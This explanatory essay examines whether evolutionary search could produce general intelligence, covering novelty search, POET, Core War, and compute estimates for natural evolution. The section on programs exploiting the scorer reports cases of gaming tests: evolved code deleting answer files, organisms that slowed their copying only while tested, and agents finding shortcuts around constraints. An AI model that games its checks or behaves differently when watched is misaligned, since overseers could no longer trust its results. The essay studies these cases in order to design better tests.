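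The first robot to enter a dead end gets a high score, but once several have finished there, another one gets a very low score. The computer stops the search when a robot reaches the goal, but distance to the goal does not affect breeding. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the same algorithm with random scores. Each run on the two enclosed mazes could test up to 250,000 robots.

| What the algorithm rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
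|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 | No runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average, while the ordinary fitness function needed 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal, which seems like a sensible measure of progress, worked no better than assigning random scores.

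The last column shows where novelty search itself breaks down. With two outer walls missing, robots could wander into an endless empty area, where almost any change of direction led somewhere new. Reaching most of those places didn't help the population learn about mazes. A search over general programs would face this problem on a larger scale, because programs can differ in endless useless ways. Somebody would have to choose which differences count, as Lehman and Stanley did when they chose to compare robots by their finishing points.

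### Breeding the tests as well

Clune thinks it unrealistic to define intelligence and then select for it, since any such score would almost certainly be flat in places and deceptive in others. He proposes an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn as much of the design as possible. It has three parts:

- **Learned architectures.** A search procedure chooses how to arrange and connect the parts of a neural network, instead of leaving this to engineers.
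- **Learned learning rules.** An outer loop trains a network over many tasks so that it becomes faster at learning new ones. Evolution did something similar when it produced brains that learn during an animal's life.
- **Generated environments.** The algorithm creates its own training tasks, including the rewards, and presents them in an order that the learner can cope with.

Researchers had worked on the first two for decades. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied, and he hoped it could avoid the need for an intelligence test. His preferred version is an open-ended search, which keeps producing new and useful things without a fixed final goal. It would generate increasingly varied challenges along with agents that can meet them, and general intelligence might eventually appear as the solution to some of those challenges. He writes that "we will know it when we see it",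 but a person or another test would still be needed to check the results.

An early example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Clune developed with Rui Wang, Lehman and Stanley. It breeds obstacle courses together with neural networks that control a simulated two-legged robot:

1. Start with an easy course and train a controller on it.
2. When the controller does well enough, copy the course and change it slightly, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller tree stump.
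3. Test existing controllers on the new course. Reject the course if it is too hard for all of them or too easy for any of them.
4. Give the new course a copy of the controller that did best on it, and train that copy there.
5. Keep training on the old courses too, and let a controller from one course take over another if it does better there.

The transfers help when a controller has stopped improving. If it has settled into a poor way of walking on its own course, a controller that learned a better way on another course may replace it. The difficulty limits in step 3 also avoid flat scores, because on every new course some controllers already do better than others.

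For a 2019 paper, POET's developers took difficult courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new controllers directly on them with the same optimisation method. Direct training got stuck, and some controllers learned to stop before an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A simpler curriculum that moved step by step from flat ground to the target course also failed on the hardest targets. This is good evidence that POET's indirect routes to solutions helped. However, all the courses came from one simulator with a few adjustable features, so even unlimited training on them would not expose a robot to tasks such as opening a door or solving a chess problem.

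More flexible generators can describe many more kinds of task. Clune was also working on neural networks that generate training data for other networks. One of them produced images that people could not recognise, but a student network learned to recognise handwritten digits from them four times faster than from real examples. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), by Maxence Faldor and colleagues, used a language model to write simulated environments as code and a model of human interests to help select new and worthwhile tasks.

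The endless practice that generated tasks give a learner can also make a familiar test much less informative. The ARC Prize Foundation describes a loop in which a model writes millions of ARC-like puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that leading models have had this kind of dense exposure to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the puzzles' usual colour numbering although the prompt didn't mention it.

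### Competition between candidates

Making candidates compete can also produce a test that gets harder over time. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. At every time step the survivors split a fixed number of points, so a warrior scores more by lasting longer and by eliminating others. A small language model wrote the mutations, and MAP-Elites kept the population varied.

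The team first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents. For 96.3% of the opponents, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average evolved warrior could win or draw against only 27.9% of the opponents, because it had adapted to just one.

They then ran the search in rounds, each of which evolved a warrior against the champions from earlier rounds. The team tested the champions from 96 such runs against 317 human-written warriors not used in training. The champions' average performance rose over the rounds, and one of the strongest beat about 80% of the human-written warriors.

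Competition can also go in circles, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Using up to ten earlier champions as opponents, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of these cycles by 77%. However, each new champion then makes up a smaller share of the opposition, so the test changes less from round to round. Lehman and Stanley describe two other common failures of competitive evolution. Both sides may settle for mediocre strategies, or one may get so far ahead that the other no longer gets any useful signal.

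Even a contest that never stalls rewards only the abilities that help win it. Clune makes this point about programs that learn by playing themselves, noting that no amount of practice at Go will teach such a program to drive or write poetry. Core War allows any computation in principle, but most of the abilities people would expect of an AGI don't help a warrior win.

### Programs that exploit the scorer

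Selection favours anything that raises the score, including mistakes in the scorer itself. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected cases in which this happened:

- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some instead grew tall and rigid and fell over, which gave them a high speed for the length of the test.
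- In a program-writing experiment, the scorer compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the scorer gave perfect marks to it and to all its rivals.
- Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made self-copying programs copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated the fast ones. The population evolved to recognise the inputs used there and to stop copying during the test, then copied quickly once back in the main environment.

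None of these programs had to understand the test. Random changes produced the behaviour, and selection kept it because it scored well. The problem remains when the search draws on a language model's knowledge. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that builds evolutionary systems, says its work has produced self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in real use, and agents that find shortcuts around their constraints.

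Write-protecting the answer files would have prevented the second case. The other two need better tests, and a common defence is to keep some of them private. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps 110 of its 135 games private and designed them to differ from the public ones. This defence fails if the computer uses the private results to choose parents, because it then selects for whatever happens to work on those games. The designers then need a new private set.

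Running a candidate again can show whether it succeeded by luck. If a random player has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a level, then about 1,000 out of 10 million will solve it, but hardly any will solve it twice. A program that always plays the same lucky moves will pass every repeat, so it must also be tested on a new level.

Ofria's experiment shows why the tests may have to keep changing. When he made the test inputs resemble those of the main environment, mutants appeared that sped up their copying at random, only some of the time, and so sometimes passed. Repeating the tests helps, because a mutant that speeds up half the time has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten in a row.

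Making new tests of general ability takes a lot of human work. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation set up its own game studio and paid about 500 members of the public to play, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them could finish it. Within six months of the launch, a model had scored 99.9%, and the foundation was already considering what the next test should measure.

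## How much computation did natural evolution use, and was it lucky?

Natural selection is the only search known to have produced general intelligence, so the amount of computation it used is an obvious guide to how much an artificial search might need. Researchers have estimated that amount by adding up the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the last billion years. They measure computation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers) and a computer's speed in FLOP/s (operations per second).

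### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom asked what a genetic algorithm would have to compute to repeat evolution's work. Testing the candidates is usually the most expensive part of the loop, and a test of intelligence would plausibly have to simulate a brain as it develops, learns and thinks. They therefore counted neurons instead of organisms. This leaves out bacteria and similar cells, which outnumber insects by several hundred billion to one. The calculation has five steps:

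1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time.
2. Give each of them 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. Honeybees have nearly a million, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand, so this errs on the high side. The total is 10²⁴.
3. Multiply by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons.
4. Replay a billion years in one year. The computer must then run a billion times faster than life did, which is like simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.
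5. Multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron.

The last step is the most uncertain because the computation needed per neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that also divides the cell into many compartments can take about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units might need only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

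Most of the neurons in the estimate belong to insects, and people hardly affect the total. Before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with under 10¹¹ neurons each, so they had less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

Shulman and Bostrom reported a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The high end follows from their inputs, since 10³⁴ × 10¹⁰ is 10⁴⁴, but the low end should be 10³⁴ at 1 FLOP/s per neuron. Reaching 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with only 0.001 FLOP/s. They may have counted the reduction from using simplified models twice.

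Correcting the slip slightly strengthens their conclusion that the computation is far out of reach. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, did 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster every 6.7 years. After a century at that pace, a machine like K would do just under 10³¹ FLOP/s, almost the reported low end. Reaching the corrected low end would take another 20 years.

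These figures are speeds, and they assume the computation finishes in one year. Multiplying them by the number of seconds in a year, about 3 × 10⁷, gives a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. A computer that took ten years would need a tenth of the speed to perform the same total.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for a different purpose. She wanted to predict when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and one of them was the computation that evolution used. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out her inputs:

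10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The first number is a billion years in seconds, roughly rounded (3 × 10¹⁶ would be closer). The last is Cotra's figure for a nematode, a tiny roundworm, which she took as the average animal. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her reasoning that the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same over that time. Today's population would be misleading because it includes eight billion people. At Cotra's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per human brain, they do 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, almost as much as all her nematodes, but there were no people for nearly all of that billion years.

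Cotra's total is close to the low end of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, though partly by coincidence. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so 10²¹ nematodes have about 3 × 10²³. That is about thirty times fewer neurons than Shulman and Bostrom assumed, but her figure works out to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron instead of 1, so the two differences cancel. If she had used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, her total would have been more than 10,000 times higher.

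Cotra treated 10⁴¹ FLOP as a soft upper limit, assuming that the methods people design are at least as efficient as natural selection. She gave this anchor only 10% weight. She preferred anchors based on a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Their middle estimates ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on whether it did well.

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the evolution anchor. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved a weight of 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for discarding the whole biological framework, because a new approach to AI could need a completely different amount of computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends many of the report's assumptions but finds its main forecast, AGI in about the 2050s, no longer plausible.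 If AGI arrived earlier, that would not refute the evolution anchor, because the anchor is an upper limit on the computation needed.

Ege Erdil tried to check the figure using energy. He started from the sunlight that reaches the Earth and applied the Landauer limit, a theoretical minimum for the energy computation uses, to get 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that limit with the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and then with the efficiency of the whole body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. They offered the last figure as an improved upper bound.

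These numbers are too low to include all the sunlight the Earth receives, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules a second, or 5 × 10³³ joules in a billion years. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts would do more than 10⁴⁷ FLOP with that much energy. The published figures must therefore include only a small share of the sunlight, and the result depends on the share chosen. The energy method doesn't yet give a reliable limit below Cotra's estimate.

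### Evolution and today's computers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Many leading models use less. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that figure includes the later training by reinforcement learning.

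Epoch AI also estimates that the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at best, so the centre could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year.

| Computation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain, first 30 years | 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest known data centre, one year at full speed | 2 × 10²⁸ |
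| Evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs with the cheapest neurons | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Evolution, the same with the most detailed neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

Even Cotra's total is 200 trillion times larger than Grok 4's training run. The data centre would need about 4.5 trillion years to do that much computation. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and another 42 doublings, which would take about 25 years, would cut that time to about a year. But with today's chips, a data centre of that size would use almost 30,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Nearly all of the improvement would have to come from chips that do more computation per joule, and capacity can't keep doubling every seven months for long without them.

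This compares unlike things, because one training run produces one model, while evolution tested an immense number of animals. A commenter on *No, human brains are not much more efficient than computers* argues that a training run is more like the learning in a single lifetime than like evolution. On that view, the nearest biological equivalent is the first row of the table, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion seconds, which the leading training runs passed long ago.

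However, a breeding loop has to simulate many lifetimes. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to simulate a human brain, the largest data centre could simulate about 22,000 brains from birth to the age of thirty in a year. With a population of 1,000, that is 22 generations, far fewer than natural selection has had since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Any practical search would have to use smaller brains, shorter tests or a much better way of choosing what to test.

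Recent progress gives some reason to expect better methods to help. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent growth in AI models' capabilities came from improved algorithms, in addition to more computation. Those are mostly improvements to gradient descent and the networks it trains, so we can't infer from them how much less computation evolutionary search could need. But they do mean that the computation one method needs is a poor guide to what another will need.

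### What engineers could save

Nobody proposes to copy evolution exactly, and Shulman and Bostrom describe many ways to avoid its waste:

- Engineers can select for intelligence alone, as Urban also suggested. In nature a better brain often takes longer to mature, and where most animals die young, there is little time for learning to pay off.
- They can skip metabolism, since computers run on electricity.
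- They can leave out contests that have little to do with thinking, such as the one between immune systems and parasites.
- They can stop making changes that have always been fatal, and use what they learn from one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. Natural selection does neither.
- They can help a population past local optima, by exploring more widely or by providing a series of gradually harder tests.
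- They can use shorter tests, since judging a candidate probably takes far less computation than simulating its brain for a whole natural life.
- They can use abstract environments, such as simple games or mathematical worlds, instead of a realistic savannah or ocean.

Some of these savings would reduce the totals in the table less than they seem to. Both estimates begin with the first nervous systems and count only what neurons did, which already excludes the billions of years in which cells evolved their chemistry, so subtracting metabolism would count the same saving twice.

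Shorter tests would save less computation than human lifespans suggest, because most of the animals in the estimates lived short lives. Cutting a thirty-year human life to one hour would save a factor of more than 250,000, while cutting a nematode's life of about three weeks to one hour would save a factor of about 500.

For all Shulman and Bostrom knew, the total saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). These possibilities have very different consequences:

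| Saving | From 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | From 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³⁶ | 3 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

A saving of ten orders of magnitude from the lower total leaves a search that would occupy the largest data centre for over a thousand years. That is far too long now, but a few more years of growth at the recent rate would make it feasible. A saving of 25 orders would leave less computation than one human brain does in a minute, which can't be enough to evolve anything like a brain. From the higher total, the same saving leaves slightly less than Grok 4's training run used. The search could therefore be anywhere from impossible to already feasible, and Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be large enough for the argument from evolutionary algorithms to succeed.

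### Bodies and surroundings

Both estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and their environment. An animal's brain develops in a body that has to find food, escape predators and compete with other animals. The physical world provided all this for natural evolution, but a computer would have to simulate it, or at least something that served the same purpose.

Sempere thinks this omission makes the evolution anchor much less convincing, because the missing computation might add many orders of magnitude. Jennifer Lin raised the same objection and added that somebody has to define a range of brain designs wide enough to include the ones evolution found. She did not expect simulation to hold AI back, given how far virtual reality had already come, but thought it might account for a large part of the total computation.

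Estimates of how much computation evolution used vary enormously. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Sempere's own figures run from 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, which would be negligible next to 10⁴¹. The blogger meanderingmoose estimated 10⁶⁰ for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

Shulman and Bostrom thought the best environment for evolving intelligence was unlikely to be the one most like nature. An artificial environment could reward reasoning directly, whereas natural selection also favored fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. They considered putting the evolving programs into robots, which would remove the need to simulate surroundings. But robots have to act in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

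Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the simplest world that could still produce intelligence, and gave up. They realised that any answer would be a guess about what might have been enough, whereas the evolution anchor was meant to rely on something that had actually happened. The same uncertainty affects how much computation engineers could save. If a simple game is a good enough environment, simulating the surroundings takes very little computation and abstract tests save a lot. If it isn't, engineers lose that saving and have to spend computation on simulating richer surroundings.

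### Was evolution lucky?

All these figures describe one planet where the search succeeded. If intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets like ours, faithfully repeating the process until it succeeded would take about a million attempts, raising 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil would allow for an increase as large as this.

Our existence doesn't rule out that evolution was lucky to produce intelligence, because planets where it failed to do so have no intelligent observers. This is an observation selection effect, in which how we get evidence affects what evidence we can get.

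Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and wake up in one of the rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of a set of observers called the reference class, which here is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, since everyone wakes up in a room either way. You then see that your number is 10 or lower. This was certain with heads but had only a 1% chance with tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails.

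The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Tails produces 100 times as many people, so before seeing your number you should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Seeing a low number then exactly cancels this.

| | Chance of heads before you see the number | Chance of heads after you see a low number |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 99% |
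| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

Suppose that evolution produces intelligence either on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. If the reference class is intelligent beings that evolved, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves the odds even, because all such beings find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes the first possibility about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, because it implies that many times more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured the second by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not so hard to evolve.

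Even under SIA, our observations favour a middling difficulty for evolving intelligence, rather than the lowest possible. We arrived about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, there would be fewer late arrivals like us, and older civilisations might have settled the Earth first.

Many people will find it suspicious that SIA supports such strong conclusions about biology without any biological evidence. SIA has other suspicious implications, for instance that anyone who gives some chance to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. To judge whether evolution was lucky, people who reject SIA need evidence that is not distorted by the selection effect.

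### Intelligence in other animals

Some of that evidence comes from animals that are not our ancestors. We were bound to find that everything necessary for our existence had evolved at least once, however unlikely it was, but not that any of it had evolved a second time. Shulman and Bostrom give echolocation as an example of a trait that people did not need. Suppose echolocation appears either on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, and that these two hypotheses initially seemed equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first, even under SSA.

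Moravec had already argued from the independent evolution of large brains in octopuses and crows that intelligence is feasible. The dates strengthen his argument. Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. We separated from crows about 300 million years ago and from elephants about 100 million years ago. Yet a captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Memory, complex learning and tool use have therefore evolved several times from simple beginnings, so it is hard to believe that each case took extraordinary luck.

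This evidence has two gaps. All these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems may have been arbitrarily hard to evolve in the first place. The ancestor might also have had some obscure feature that made its descendants' brains easy to improve. Eyes may be a parallel, since they evolved in many separate lineages but all use proteins called opsins, which the animals' shared ancestor already had.

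No species outside the human line has reached human-level intelligence. Octopus or crow brains may work in ways that don't extend much further, just as a program that beats everyone at chess can't easily learn to do anything else. In slides on the same subject, Shulman listed the remaining possibilities: human intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last step from animals like chimpanzees is hard, or our wormlike ancestor happened to have an unusually extensible kind of brain.

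The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last step to it was hard. Humans have driven many species to extinction and now occupy the niche that another tool-using species would need. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

### The timing of hard steps

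The other kind of evidence is how long evolution took. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed in the 1980s that intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve on Earth, the same order of magnitude as the total time the planet can support life. He saw no reason for the two to match, since evolution's typical time could have been far shorter or far longer than a star's lifetime. If it were far shorter, we would expect to have appeared early. So it is probably far longer, and most planets like ours become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

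Carter's argument suggests that evolution was lucky, but the same reasoning also limits how many lucky events there could have been. A step is hard if it would take longer, on average, than the planet's whole habitable period. Robin Hanson compares such steps to a series of combination locks that someone must open by guessing, all within an hour. One lock might take ten hours on average and another a million years. But among people who open every lock in time, both will have taken roughly the same time, a fraction of an hour. The gaps between hard steps are therefore very weak evidence of how hard each step was, but they are some evidence of how many there were, because a long series of locks would usually use up nearly the whole hour.

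The mathematics is short. Suppose n hard steps must happen in order, and step i has a small constant chance λᵢ of happening in each unit of time once the one before it has happened. The chance of completing all of them by time t is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

Now consider only the planets that succeed before their habitable period T ends. The fraction of these that have already succeeded by time t is

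(t / T)ⁿ,

because the λs appear above and below the line and cancel. Hanson assumed that the Earth would remain habitable for another 1.1 billion years. With a total of 5.5 billion, we arrived after 80% of the time, so the fraction of successful planets that arrive as early as we did is 0.8ⁿ:

| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that arrive as early as ours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
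| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

The date when humans appeared fits well with evolution having passed a handful of hard steps, but not at all with hundreds. Evolution therefore can't have needed a separate, extremely unlikely event for each of a long series of improvements to the brain. One or two steps could still have been of almost any difficulty.

The model assumes that a hard step is permanent, but an asteroid could wipe out every organism that carried it. Shulman and Bostrom concede that the model would then underestimate the number of hard steps, though they think the effect is modest at plausible rates of catastrophe. The model would also not detect a dead end in which nervous systems appear quickly on most planets, but the first design usually can't develop far and keeps better ones from getting established. Intelligence could then be very rare without any sign of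 it in the dates.

More recent work has both supported and challenged Carter's conclusion. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg and colleagues added the dates of several earlier transitions, such as the origins of life and of complex cells. Like Carter, they concluded that the expected transition times probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. They said the result would change given, for example, evidence that a transition had happened more than once, or an explanation other than chance for the long delays.

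Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady and colleagues proposed such an explanation in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025). They suggest there may have been no hard steps. For most of its history the Earth could not have supported animals like us, partly because the air held too little oxygen. Each major innovation may have followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it. Innovations that seem to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first. If this is right, the match that puzzled Carter is no coincidence, because slow changes in the planet set the pace of evolution.

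For AI, the timing of any hard steps matters more than their number. Even if the origin of life was extremely unlikely, engineers don't have to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom infer from the model that at most one hard step has probably happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps in all and the last fell in that period, the chance that another did too is only about 0.4%. But with even one hard step there, a genetic algorithm that retraced evolution from the first neurons might reach something like a chimpanzee on every attempt and hardly ever get further.

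## Why is search by mutation and selection slow?

A hard step is an extreme case of a problem common to all evolutionary searches. Mutation and selection find an improvement quickly if one small change is enough, but very slowly if several changes have to happen together. The time this takes can be calculated for simple fitness landscapes.

### Counting the tests

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) describes the easiest algorithm to analyse, which keeps a single parent, a string of n bits. The computer starts with a random string and makes a copy, flipping each bit with a probability of 1/n. If the copy scores at least as well as its parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise the computer discards it and makes another.

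Suppose that fitness is the number of ones, as in the earlier search for a string of eight ones. When s zeros are left, one way to improve is to flip exactly one of them and nothing else. A particular zero has a 1/n chance of flipping, and the other bits all stay the same with a probability of (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is never less than 1/e, or about 0.37. With s zeros to choose from,

chance of an improvement ≥ s / (e·n),

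so the average wait is at most e·n/s tests. Adding up the waits from s = n down to s = 1 gives a total of at most

e·n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), or roughly e·n·ln n.

For n = 1,000 this is about 19,000 tests. A more exact formula in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) gives 16,900, partly because a random string already has about half its bits right.

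The search slows down as fewer zeros remain. With 500 left, it finds an improvement at least once every five or six tests on average, but the last zero takes about 2,700 tests. The last ten together take about 8,000, nearly half the total.

A larger population doesn't avoid this if the algorithm relies on mutation alone. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that every such algorithm with this mutation rate needs at least about 5,400 tests on average for n = 1,000. Someone who knew that each bit counted separately could flip the bits one at a time, keep the flips that helped, and finish in 1,000 tests.

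Still, 19,000 tests is very few compared with the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. *Multiplicative Drift Analysis* (2011) explains that the number of tests is also of order n·ln n when some bits matter much more than others, provided that fitness is the sum of the bits' contributions.

### When several changes must come together

Now suppose that every n-bit string scores zero except the string of all ones. Selection then can't favor strings that are closer to the target, so the search takes about 2ⁿ tests, which is about a million for n = 20 and about 10³⁰¹ for n = 1,000.

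Many landscapes lie between these extremes. The search may climb easily to a local optimum and then need to change k particular bits at once, because changing only some of them lowers the score. For the robot below the wall, k was 2. The chance of flipping exactly those k bits is about 1/(e·nᵏ), so this step takes about e·nᵏ tests.

| Landscape, for n = 1,000 | Tests | Time at a million tests a second |
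|---|---|---|
| Every correct bit raises the score | 19,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| Two bits must change together | 2.7 million | 3 seconds |
| Three bits | 2.7 billion | 45 minutes |
| Five bits | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 86 years |
| Only one string scores anything | 10³⁰¹ | more than 10²⁸⁷ years |

A higher mutation rate helps a little. If each bit flips with probability 5/n instead of 1/n, the five-bit change becomes about 57 times more likely, and the wait falls from 86 years to 18 months. But the higher rate also makes the easy climb about 11 times slower, because most copies damage bits that were already right.

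These formulas are hard to apply to programs. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018) points out that their estimates depend on the size of the problem, which is hard to define for software. Nobody knows how many parts of a mind would have to change together, or how often.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods do equally well when you average their results over every possible fitness function. Some people have concluded from this that evolutionary search has no real advantage over guessing. Wolpert and Macready assumed a finite number of candidates and counted only how many different ones each method tests.

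Averaged over all possible fitness functions, a search that breeds from its worst candidates does as well as one that breeds from its best. For example, there are four two-bit strings, and if each scores 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions. Whichever three strings you test and whatever scores you see, exactly two of the 16 functions fit. One gives the fourth string a 0 and the other gives it a 1, so the scores you have seen don't help you predict the remaining one.

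But that average is mostly over functions in which similar genomes have unrelated scores. A typical function on 1,000-bit strings can only be written down as a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. The fitness functions people use are computed by fairly short programs, and similar genomes often get similar scores. For instance, Schulte and colleagues found that more than a third of randomly altered programs still passed all their tests.

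The theorems are therefore compatible with evolution succeeding on real problems, but any advantage over random guessing has to come from a match between the changes the search makes and the structure of the landscape.

### What can evolve efficiently?

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which kinds of structure are enough for mutation and selection to work efficiently. *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) summarises his model. An ideal function gives the best response to each situation an organism may face, and fitness measures how well the organism's responses agree with the ideal ones. At each step, selection picks one of the fittest from a small pool of mutants. A class of functions is "evolvable" if some encoding and mutation rule let evolution get close to any function in the class with work that grows as a fixed power of the problem's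 size rather than exponentially.

Take two ideal functions of many on-off inputs. One says yes if three particular inputs are all on. The other says yes if an odd number of those three are on, which makes it a parity function. Suppose that all combinations of inputs are equally likely and that evolution finds the relevant inputs one at a time. The candidate always applies the right kind of rule to the inputs it has found so far:

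| Relevant inputs found | Agreement with "all three on" | Agreement with "an odd number on" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 50% |
| One | 62.5% | 50% |
| Two | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three | 100% | 100% |

The first function rewards each step. With the second, a candidate that is almost right scores no better than a coin toss.

Valiant proved that both results are general. According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), he showed that functions that check whether all of a set of inputs are on, or whether at least one is, are evolvable when all combinations of inputs are equally likely, and that parity functions are not. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) adds that no choice of encoding makes parity evolvable. It also reports that linear threshold functions, which take a weighted vote of their inputs, are evolvable if the mix of situations is fixed in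 advance, but not if one mechanism has to work for every possible mix.

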